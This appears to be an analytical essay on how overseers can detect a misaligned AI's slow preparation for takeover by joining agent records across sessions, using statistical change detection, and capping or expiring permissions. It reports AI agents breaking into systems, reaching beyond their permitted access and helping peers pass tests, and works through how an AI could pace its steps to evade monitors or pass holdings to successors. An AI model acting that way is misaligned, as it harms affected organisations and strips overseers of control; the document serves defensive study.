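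Overseers can also make agents more likely to report problems. According to METR's AI readers, some agents that considered warning someone decided it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person. A firm could give every agent a simple reporting channel and train its models to use it. A thoroughly misaligned model might learn to report only trivial matters, but the agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to pass a test and help their peers, and many knew that something was wrong. With agents like these, shared dispositions could help overseers, because training one model to speak up would change the behaviour of every copy.

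## Joining records across sessions, users and companies

None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reported the plan, and different staff at OpenAI saw different warning signs. An overseer therefore can't rely on agents to report a plan, or on colleagues to share what they notice. The alternative is to routinely combine the records of many runs and search them for patterns. The computing is expensive but possible. Deciding which records belong together is harder, and other organisations hold many of the records an overseer would want.

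### From single records to a shortlist

The overseer records each run, summarises the record, groups summaries that share a feature, scores each group, and sends the worst-scoring groups to a human reviewer. The shared feature, called the *linking key*, might be a user account, a database that several agents opened, or the version of the model that did the work.

Overseers need records that the agents can't change. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that it is "a real weak point" if a monitor reads records that the monitored agent can edit. The software that runs the agent should therefore write the records and store them where the agent can't access them.

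In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank using agents to sign up new clients could not practically keep and process every reasoning step and tool call. Network engineers may log only one in every 1,000 packets of data, and the paper suggests similar sampling for agents, as well as recording less detail.

Sampling is a poor way to detect groundwork. In the invented firm, a sample of one run in 1,000 would contain ten runs a day. The overseer needed about 8,000 runs to notice 50 extra kept permissions a day, so collecting enough would take 800 days. If a dangerous combination were split between two runs, the chance of sampling both would be one in a million. Storing a little about every run would be better, such as the user, the model version, the systems the agent accessed and the permissions it still held at the end.

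A summary can also omit the evidence. If an overseer asks an AI model whether anything in a run was dangerous, the model may well leave out a permission the agent kept, because one kept permission isn't dangerous on its own. Isak and Dressman make a similar point about misuse by people, where nobody can tell in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter once someone combines it with the others. A form with fixed questions, including which permissions the agent kept, is safer than a free-form summary.

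Light filters cause the same problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the compute overhead of one safety check from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the first flagged. This works when a single conversation shows the harm. Runs that contain groundwork would pass the light check, so the overseer has to join the records before discarding any.

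### Why the linking key is the hard choice

A person who misuses an AI system usually does it through an account, which makes the account an obvious key for joining the records of that person's plan. A misaligned model may instead act through thousands of accounts whose owners know nothing about its aims. An overseer who joins records by user would then split the evidence of the model's plan across thousands of separate histories.

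Suppose the invented firm has 5,000 employees who use agents, and 1,000 computer systems, 40 of which together control staff access. Over 200 days, well-behaved agents keep about 20,000 permissions, spread evenly over employees and systems. A misaligned model adds 200 more, five on each of the 40 systems, using a different employee's account each time.

| Linking key | Permissions expected in an affected group | Permissions found | Excess in standard deviations |
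|---|---|---|---|
| User | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Single system | 20 | 25 | 1.1 |
| Effect (all 40 systems that control staff access) | 800 | 1,000 | 7.1 |
| Model version (all runs) | 20,000 | 20,200 | 1.4 |

Joining records by user reveals nothing, since many employees will have five kept permissions by chance. Joining them by model version puts all the groundwork in one group, but it is hard to find among everything else the model did. Only the third key, which joins records by what the permissions make possible, produces an excess that can't plausibly be due to chance.

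The overseer must already know that the 40 systems belong together to use that key. The firm can't test every possible set of 40, so its experts would have to work out which systems someone would need to lock out its staff. If they overlook an important group, the overseer will probably overlook it too.

The model version is more useful as a second key, because a later model may continue the groundwork, and an overseer who restarted the count with each version would lose the earlier steps. Once a group stands out, the overseer can check whether the excess began when the firm installed a new model, or whether another model leaves fewer permissions in place when it does the same work.

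Joining by resource has already worked outside AI companies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times.

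These researchers could start from the places the agents had touched, without OpenAI's records of which agent did what. The wiki was an easy case because there had been almost no activity on it for years. A few hundred extra visits to a popular website would be much harder to notice.

### Systems built to catch people

Anthropic described its Clio system in December 2024, when most people still used AI models as chatbots. A model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. The model then names and summarises each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. In a test on about 19,000 artificial conversations, Clio identified the true topics with 94% accuracy. yuqianfu, a writer who compares how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor agents, sees Clio as part of Anthropic's wider effort to turn manual inspection into a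 repeatable workflow.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules. Clio could connect the accounts because it groups conversations by similarity instead of by user. Grouping by similarity is closer to what an overseer of a misaligned model needs, but the model's groundwork for a takeover may not look similar from run to run. If one agent keeps a permission while translating a manual and another keeps one while paying invoices, Clio would probably put them in different groups. To protect privacy, Clio also leaves out groups with too few users, so an analyst might never see a rare pattern.

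In 2025 Anthropic described a related method for monitoring agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can start with an overview and open the details where something looks wrong. The method can expose a click farm, which inflates advertising figures through many automated visits whose individual clicks are harmless. Groundwork for a takeover is difficult to detect this way because a detail found in 1% of runs has to be included in both rounds of summary.

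Isak and Dressman (2026) reported fuller error rates for their detector, Magnet. They found that some models gave people more harmful help when a request was spread over separate sessions, and they built Magnet to detect such requests. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, an AI model reads the assistant's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0).

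Magnet then combines a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts as present if it appeared in any of them. For an attack with five components, if three sessions produce 10000, 00100 and 10000, the combined list is 10100, or two components out of five. Magnet flags the user when the list contains a chosen fraction of the components. Repeated and harmless sessions don't change the list, so they can't lower that fraction.

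Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios:

| Detector | Share of attacks caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judge a user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95%, calculated from its combined score |

Most of the improvement came from joining sessions, since Magnet caught only slightly more than the simpler method that also joined them. Magnet still missed a quarter of the attacks, and it can find only attacks that experts have put on the list. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices.

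If the balanced test set was about half attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged around 3.6% of the rest. At that rate, a million innocent users would produce about 36,000 false alarms. Real users might be easier to clear than the test's harmless cases, though, because some of those cases appear to have been failed attacks.

All three systems were designed to counter human misuse, and adapting them takes more than changing the linking key. If an overseer applied Magnet's method to a whole model version, a model with thousands of users might produce every component on the list within days, whether or not it was misaligned. The overseer would have to apply the list to smaller groups of records, such as those for one project or set of systems, and compare the components found in each group with those that well-behaved agents normally leave there.

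The list would change too. Magnet records harmful material that a person has obtained and can take away, such as a fake login page. Isak and Dressman point out that the defender then has nothing shared to inspect and must reconstruct the total from records. Groundwork inside a firm is easier to inspect, because the permissions, files and accounts are still there. A weekly inventory of every permission agents hold would include all 200 in the example, even if the firm had lost the records of the runs that left them. It would not cover influence or resources that an AI had gained elsewhere.

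### OpenAI's monitoring and its search of old records

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes monitoring an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome its users would not have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

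OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no percentages, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, explored its user's other machines, and tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines.

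"Low-severity" is a reasonable label for that step in a single session, but groundwork for a takeover might consist of hundreds of similar steps. OpenAI describes the monitor as joining actions within one session, so 200 sessions with one odd step each could appear as 200 minor incidents unless someone also joined the alerts across sessions.

By October, OpenAI had added more layers of monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that can read the full transcript. The system covers all training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It also covers evaluations and employees' use of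 Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI therefore has much of the data it would need to join records across runs.

The severity scores can still be wrong. Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that after an incident on September 20, OpenAI found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitoring had rated some of them less severely than expected. An overseer who joined only the high-severity alerts would have missed some of these cases.

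OpenAI is also searching records from before these safeguards existed. The records total roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, a Reuters story in The Standard. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent these notices by September 26.

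OpenAI has said the review costs more than $500,000 a day and expects it to take months. The Indian Express reports that the company plans to devote more computing power to it. At $500,000 a day, three months of review would cost about $45 million, or $900 per terabyte of data.

OpenAI says in a post, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, that reviewers are working backwards month by month. They are in effect joining records by what the actions did, because they look for unauthorised access or changes to websites, actions involving passwords, use of software interfaces, and sensitive credentials.

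The search has found real cases. Mediafax reports that on August 11 OpenAI identified a June 18 intrusion into a portal of Australia's public health insurance system. But some of the 100 notices may not concern break-ins, because The News International quotes OpenAI as saying that it prefers to notify an organisation even when it is unclear whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public.

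The review shows that a company can search an enormous archive after the fact, but unauthorised access is comparatively easy to find. Anyone who reads the record of a single run can see that it is suspicious, whereas groundwork made of permitted steps would show up only when reviewers combined records. The search would probably take much less work if the agents' software had recorded the relevant facts in fixed fields from the beginning.

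### How the law adds up small events

US banks already have to treat some groups of small cash transactions as one. Rules implementing the Bank Secrecy Act require them to report large cash transactions, for which the long-standing threshold is $10,000. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together. A $6,000 deposit in the morning and a $5,000 deposit in the afternoon therefore count as $11,000, which the bank must report.

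Banks link deposits by the person who benefits, even if someone else carries the cash to the bank. A model acting through many users' accounts is similar, although a bank has to add the deposits together only if it knows they are connected. Banks add up deposits within a single day, so someone could deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday without triggering a report. But splitting transactions to avoid a report is a separate crime, called *structuring*, even if the money was obtained legally and the transactions take place on different days or at different banks.

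Whether splitting up transactions counts as structuring depends on the person's purpose, and an AI's records may not show its purpose. An overseer could more easily copy the duty to add up transactions, because that duty applies whatever the customer intends.

European law instead links financial firms' computer failures by root cause. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires firms to group related incidents that share a root cause, according to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. One of its thresholds is more than 100,000 affected clients. If a faulty update caused four outages that each affected 30,000 different clients, no single outage would pass that threshold, but together they would affect 120,000.

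All of a misaligned model's steps also share a root cause, the model's aims. But DORA's method needs the cause to connect incidents, and investigators usually establish it only after connecting them. A firm could start with a provisional cause, such as the same model version leaving the same kind of permission in place, and drop it if a project template turned out to be responsible.

AI incident rules are less developed. Gomez and colleagues examined the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law on advanced AI models, and found that both assess incidents individually. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining incidents. The EU law acknowledges that harm can spread on a large scale but doesn't explain how to detect a pattern. Both laws also generally require harm before a company has to report. A company therefore wouldn't have to report 200 harmless steps, because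 each would be assessed separately and none would have caused harm. SB 53 makes a partial exception to the harm requirement for a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, which is covered even without confirmed harm.

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure with eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents. One criterion groups incidents that share a technical cause, a capability or a context within a set period. This grouping mattered in a case where people used an AI system to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might have received a moderate severity score, but the procedure escalated the whole set.

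They also propose *tolerance-based monitoring* for ongoing harms with no clear beginning or end. Banks expect some fraud losses and escalate when losses exceed an agreed level. A regulator could similarly require AI companies to report abnormal changes in how often agents keep permissions. This would help if the rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, but slow groundwork might raise it only to 1.01%, which would fall within any practical tolerance.

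### Records that overseers cannot easily join

The records may belong to different companies. For example, an agent at one firm might register a new supplier, and an agent at another firm might approve payments to it. Arora told The Indian Express that there are no good tools yet for watching interactions between two organisations' AI systems.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a shared format for agents' records, covering which model an agent used, which tools it called and what data it accessed. Companies could then compare a few fields without exchanging whole transcripts. The organisation whose website or database the agents use can also count visits from every company's agents. But somebody still has to combine these counts, and competitors may be reluctant to disclose them.

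Some business customers don't allow their AI provider to keep any content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and previews a system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Software searches related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem it finds.

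This is a good answer to the claim that monitoring across sessions always requires a provider's staff to read private material. The drawback is that OpenAI's staff cannot open the content behind an alert, so they depend on the customer to investigate and share what it finds. If a pattern spanned two customers, OpenAI might have to recognise it from those brief signals. The company was still testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start introducing it in September.

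Open-weight models create a larger gap because anyone can download the weights and run copies on private machines, and the developer receives no records. An organisation that uses such a model can keep its own logs, and banks, code hosts and cloud companies can record what agents do on their services. But these records would reveal little about what an AI does on a machine whose owner logs nothing, so overseers would have to concentrate on the places where its actions affect something outside that machine.

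Joining records also threatens the privacy of honest users. A firm that connects everything 5,000 employees have asked an AI to do will learn about their health, their mistakes and their opinions of their managers. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want privacy rules in the shared format from the start, including limits on who may read records and how long companies keep them.

The fields most useful for linking a misaligned model's actions are not personal, so linking records conflicts less with privacy than it first appears. To count permissions on the 40 systems, an overseer needs the date, the system and the model version, but not the employee's name or the conversation. The firm could delete conversations after 30 days and keep these few fields for years. If it deleted everything after 30 days, it would lose most of the evidence of a 200-day plan before the plan's last step. Even with these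 fields, an investigator who found an excess of permissions might still need the conversations to explain it, and some of those would be gone.

AI monitors may share the faults of the agents they watch, as METR's AI readers could have. To guard against this, a company can use a model from another developer, plant known bad patterns in the records to see whether the monitor finds them, and have people check a random sample of what it clears. Ordinary software has no aims to share with the agents, and it can do some of the work. For example, it can count permissions on a list of systems, though it can't decide which systems belong on the list.

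Outsiders can also check the monitoring if companies give them enough access. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, complains in a letter that OpenAI let the investigators of the Hugging Face attack see only one week of data. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who may receive access to its monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models have tried to work covertly against the company and whether its safeguards would detect such attempts. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

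## Detection time against time to irreversible harm

A firm that has joined its records still has to find the groundwork in time. The *detection delay* is the time from the first step of groundwork to its recognition by the overseers. They then need time to respond, for instance by withdrawing permissions or suspending the model. The firm is safe if

D + R < H

D is the detection delay, R is the response time, and H is the time from the first step until humans can no longer undo the harm.

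The International Atomic Energy Agency follows a similar rule when it checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its glossary, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, states that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. Conversion time excludes final assembly, so inspectors have a little extra time to respond. The glossary also accepts slower detection in states where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material. An overseer of AI systems should hesitate to copy that exception, because a misaligned AI may behave well in order to earn lighter checks.

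In the Hugging Face case, D was nearly ten weeks, and the break-in happened within that time. Overseers can't count on stopping the last step instead, because it may take almost no time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by the security company Mandiant. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to a second group, which does the damage. The median time between a break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

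### The race in the invented firm

Suppose the harm becomes irreversible once the AI gains its 200th extra permission. The firm has 10,000 runs a day and a base rate of 1%, and it uses the earlier sample-size formula with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and 90% power. If the AI gains x extra permissions a day, the formula gives a detection delay of about 1,890/x² days, while the AI needs 200/x days to reach the 200th.

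| Extra steps a day | Days to take 200 steps | Days to detect the rise | Extra steps taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.8 | 38 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.7 | 95 |
| 5 | 40 | 76 | All 200 |

The overseer detects the AI in time in the first two cases but not in the third. At about 9.5 steps a day, detection takes as long as the AI needs to finish, 21 days. If the firm takes three days to respond, it also fails to stop an AI that takes more than about 55 steps a day, because such an AI finishes in under four days, leaving less than one day for detection.

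The firm can improve its chances by cleaning up the permissions its honest agents leave behind. If its software starts returning most permissions automatically and the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the extra steps are much easier to notice among the ordinary ones. At 5 extra steps a day, the detection delay falls from 76 days to about 8, by which time the AI has taken about 40 of its 200 steps. The overseer would now detect any AI taking more than about one extra step a day before it completed all 200.

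These figures assume that the overseer is counting the right kind of step, that runs are independent, and that the count begins on the same day as the groundwork. They also assume a known and steady base rate, which is the most doubtful assumption for the slowest AI. Five extra steps a day raise the rate by only 0.05 percentage points. If the rate normally drifts by 0.25 points from week to week, as in the earlier example, the overseer is unlikely to notice the increase.

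### Checking every day instead of once

The test in the table collects a fixed number of runs before giving a result. A *sequential* test updates its result after each new record and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories.

The overseer could look for 5 extra steps a day by keeping a running total. Each day she adds the number of kept permissions and subtracts 102.5, which is halfway between the usual 100 and the suspected 105. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero. Ordinary days lower the total by 2.5 on average, and days with groundwork raise it by 2.5. She raises the alarm when the total reaches 85.

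The reset matters because she doesn't know when the groundwork will start. Without the reset, a year of ordinary days would take the total to around −900, and the AI could then lay groundwork for a year before the total climbed back to zero.

By a standard approximation, a threshold of 85 gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. At 5 extra steps a day, the average detection delay is about 31 days and the slowest AI needs 40, so the overseer usually detects the preparation in time, which she did not do in the table. But the delay varies a lot, and in roughly one case in four it would be longer than 40 days. The same running total would catch 20 extra steps a day in about five days and 50 in about two.

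Most of this improvement comes from accepting more false alarms. The fixed test had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each 76-day period, or about one false alarm every 200 years. If the firm set the running total's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, the average delay would be about 65 days. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes this trade-off as the fundamental problem.

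In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are very rare, almost no method has a shorter worst-case average delay than Page's. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that he compared all methods whose false alarms are at least a chosen time apart on average. The worst case combines the worst possible starting time with the most misleading records before it.

In its basic form, the threshold is the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of later work. Each tenfold cut in false alarms therefore adds about the same amount to the delay, which is about 18 days for the slowest AI in the example. Detecting that AI takes 31 days on average with one false alarm every 1,000 days, but about 48 days, which is too late, with one every 10,000 days.

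Lorden's worst case, which the 2021 survey calls pessimistic, seems reasonable here because an AI might choose when to start preparing. A wide search multiplies false alarms here too. Keeping a separate total for each of 1,000 kinds of step would produce about one false alarm a day.

### What waiting costs the AI

An AI that takes one step a week would get past any of these tests, but moving that slowly is risky for the AI. The firm may retrain or replace it, the permissions it has collected may expire, and other AIs may gain power first.

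*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how the risk of shutdown can make waiting pointless. In one example, an AI earns one unit of reward at each time step, values each later step 1% less than the one before, and has a 1% chance of being shut down at every step. It can expect rewards worth about 50 units if it stays under human control, or 99 units minus whatever it loses in the takeover if it seizes control. It therefore seizes control if that loss is below about 49 units. It does so either immediately or never, because nothing improves while it waits.

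Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, so his AI has no use for groundwork. If groundwork raises the chance of success, waiting another day makes sense when

q′(1 − h) > q

where q is the AI's chance of success if it acts today, q′ is its chance if it acts tomorrow, and h is the chance that it loses its opportunity overnight. Suppose h is 0.3%, which corresponds to a model that stays in use for about 11 months on average. An AI with a 50% chance today should wait if it expects better than about 50.15% tomorrow. Five more permissions could easily make that much difference.

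At this rate, the AI has an 89% chance of lasting through a 40-day plan, a 55% chance of lasting 200 days and a 30% chance of lasting 400. The risk of replacement therefore does little to deter the slowest AI in the table. That risk matters much more if the firm has already cut its base rate to 0.1%, because the AI must then spread its steps over more than 200 days to avoid detection.

Commercial models last about that long. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in its version name. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year by the same measure. Many customers probably switch sooner, when a better model comes out.

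But retirement puts less pressure on an AI than these dates suggest. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. An AI that learned of its retirement on the first day could spread 200 steps over those 60 days at about 3.3 a day, which is slower than any case in the table. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make old models available again, so an AI might not regard retirement as final.

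Whether an AI has reason to wait also depends on what it wants. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months. It has no reason to prepare for a takeover a year away. He also imagines a model at a second-tier AI company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. By then, many AIs with different values may be competing for power, and the model might get a small share or nothing. But he notes that fast progress in AI could make the wait short enough for even an impatient model.

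An AI that cannot take over now and would lose too much by waiting might prefer to negotiate. *Making deals with early schemers* argues that misaligned AIs too weak to have a reasonable chance of takeover may have no other good options, so humans might be able to offer them something better. A deal could give overseers information that no record contains, but it depends on the AI believing that humans will keep their side.

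The main reply is that preparations can outlast the model that made them. When the firm switches models, the old model's permissions, supplier accounts and documents remain unless someone removes them. A successor with similar aims could use them without any contact with the old model, much as OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on July 19 with material that earlier agents had left behind.

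A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that the stranger an AI's aims are, the less it may be able to expect its successors to share them. An AI that wants to seize energy and other resources to answer more queries correctly may expect the next model to want the same, because training would push both in that direction. An AI that wants every chimpanzee to have six fingers on its right hand and four on its left could not expect this. The commenter thought the first type of AI more likely, but not by much.

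Replacing a model is therefore a useful defence only if the firm also withdraws everything the old model held. Otherwise the new model starts with whatever the old one collected.

### Intruders who waited for years

Human hackers have prepared in this way. One such group is Volt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese government. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners concluded in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group was positioning itself inside American infrastructure so that it could disrupt services in a future crisis or war. Its targets were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water.

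In some networks, CISA and its partners found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years. The intruders did very little once inside, apart from learning about the network, and came back over the years to check that their access still worked. The agencies inferred the group's purpose partly from its choice of targets, which didn't fit ordinary spying. An overseer of AI systems could reason similarly and worry more about permissions that have little use in normal work but would be valuable in a lockout, even if there are only a few of them.

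Officials and outside researchers disagree about how, or whether, Volt Typhoon's campaign ended. In 2025, a National Security Agency official said that the group had "really failed" to stay hidden in American networks, according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. The government and private companies had found the intruders and told others how to look for them. The group had earlier spent ten months inside the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts.

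But in October 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that the group was still going after the same kinds of target and had become much harder to follow. Researchers at Lumen, a telecommunications company, had eventually found a repeatable pattern in the traffic it carries for many organisations. One researcher said the search had often felt like a wild goose chase.

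Kutscher reports that the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and one kind of malware went unnoticed for nearly 400. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered an intrusion this long, they could no longer find out how it had begun. These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true delays are probably longer.

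If the invented firm took 122 days to notice groundwork, it would be too late in every case in the table. Even 14 days would be too slow for an AI that takes 20 steps a day. Five years was not too long to detect Volt Typhoon, because the group was waiting for a crisis that had not come. Detection comes in time if D + R is shorter than H, and H may be very long if the intruder is patient.

Preparation by an AI agent is harder to recognize than Volt Typhoon's intrusion, because the agent is authorized to use its firm's systems and its steps look like its assigned work. A defender who found any trace of Volt Typhoon knew that something was wrong, since the group had no right to be in those networks. But the firm has advantages that the water utility lacked. It can keep complete records of what its agents do, retrain them, and take away their access without waiting for proof.

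### Limiting what AI systems hold

A firm can limit the damage a misaligned AI could do, even if the AI's conduct is identical to good work, by counting what its AI systems hold, such as permissions, instead of what they do. Nuclear inspectors also concentrate on how much material a state has. A kilogram of plutonium is equally dangerous whether or not the state acquired it honestly. A permission is also equally dangerous whether an agent kept it by accident, kept it on purpose or received it as a reward for years of good work.

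Such a count also helps the firm estimate how much harm the next decision could do. The firm has to add up the holdings of all instances and model versions, since a limit of one permission per instance would still let 200 instances hold 200 permissions between them.

*Expiry* makes every permission lapse after a set time unless someone renews it. An AI that needs 200 permissions at once then has to collect them all before the first one lapses. If permissions last 40 days, it can still work at 5 steps a day. If they last 14 days, it needs more than 14 steps a day, and the fixed test would detect that pace in about nine days. In this example, an overseer who responds immediately can stop the AI in time whenever permissions last less than 21 days. Expiry also keeps spare permissions from piling up. The firm's honest agents would leave about 2,100 in place at any time, instead of adding 36,500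 every year.

Expiring permissions mainly disrupt long tasks. If 2% of runs outlast their permissions, the firm must handle 200 renewals a day. It could renew them automatically, but a misaligned AI could then renew its own just as easily, so the firm should at least count renewals as new steps.

A *cap* limits the total. In the earlier example of 40 systems that control staff access, honest agents leave about four spare permissions a day. If these expire after seven days, there will usually be about 28. The firm could cap the number at 50, which honest agents would almost never reach by chance. If a lockout needs 200, the AI could not accumulate enough, however long it took. Without expiry, honest agents would use up the cap in less than two weeks, and the firm would have to raise it or stop work.

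Besides listing the right systems, the firm has to decide whether the cap should include permissions that agents are using for current tasks, since a misaligned AI could abuse those too. If it does, the firm must either set the cap higher or let fewer agents work on those systems at once. A trustworthy AI would then do less useful work than it could, and competitors who trusted their AI systems more might get ahead. These drawbacks grow as AI systems become more capable.

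*Human approval* applies to the last step instead of the groundwork. The firm could require two employees to agree before anyone removes the last human administrator from a system, deletes a backup or transfers a large sum. The approvers only have to notice that the step would be hard to undo and ask whether it is necessary, which they can do without detecting a plan or judging the AI's aims.

If 50 runs a day request approval for an irreversible step and each request takes ten minutes to review, one approver spends more than eight hours a day on them. Requiring two approvers per request doubles that time. If the firm classes ten times as many steps as irreversible, it needs a department of approvers. Approvers who see thousands of honest requests may stop reading them carefully. The firm should therefore keep the list of irreversible steps short and enforce it in software that the agents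 can't change. Approval offers little protection against slow institutional drift, because no single step in it is irreversible.

The firm can also delay the point at which harm becomes irreversible. Kutscher describes criminals who now destroy backups and the systems that manage them, so that victims have to pay or rebuild. He recommends keeping backups separate from ordinary accounts, in storage that nobody can alter. If the invented firm kept a copy of its staff-access records that way, employees could recover from a lockout in a day or two instead of losing their systems for good.

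A backup is useful only if people know how to restore it and can keep the firm running in the meantime. The firm would have to pay staff to practise work that its agents normally do faster and more cheaply, and it would probably be tempted to stop after a few years without an incident.
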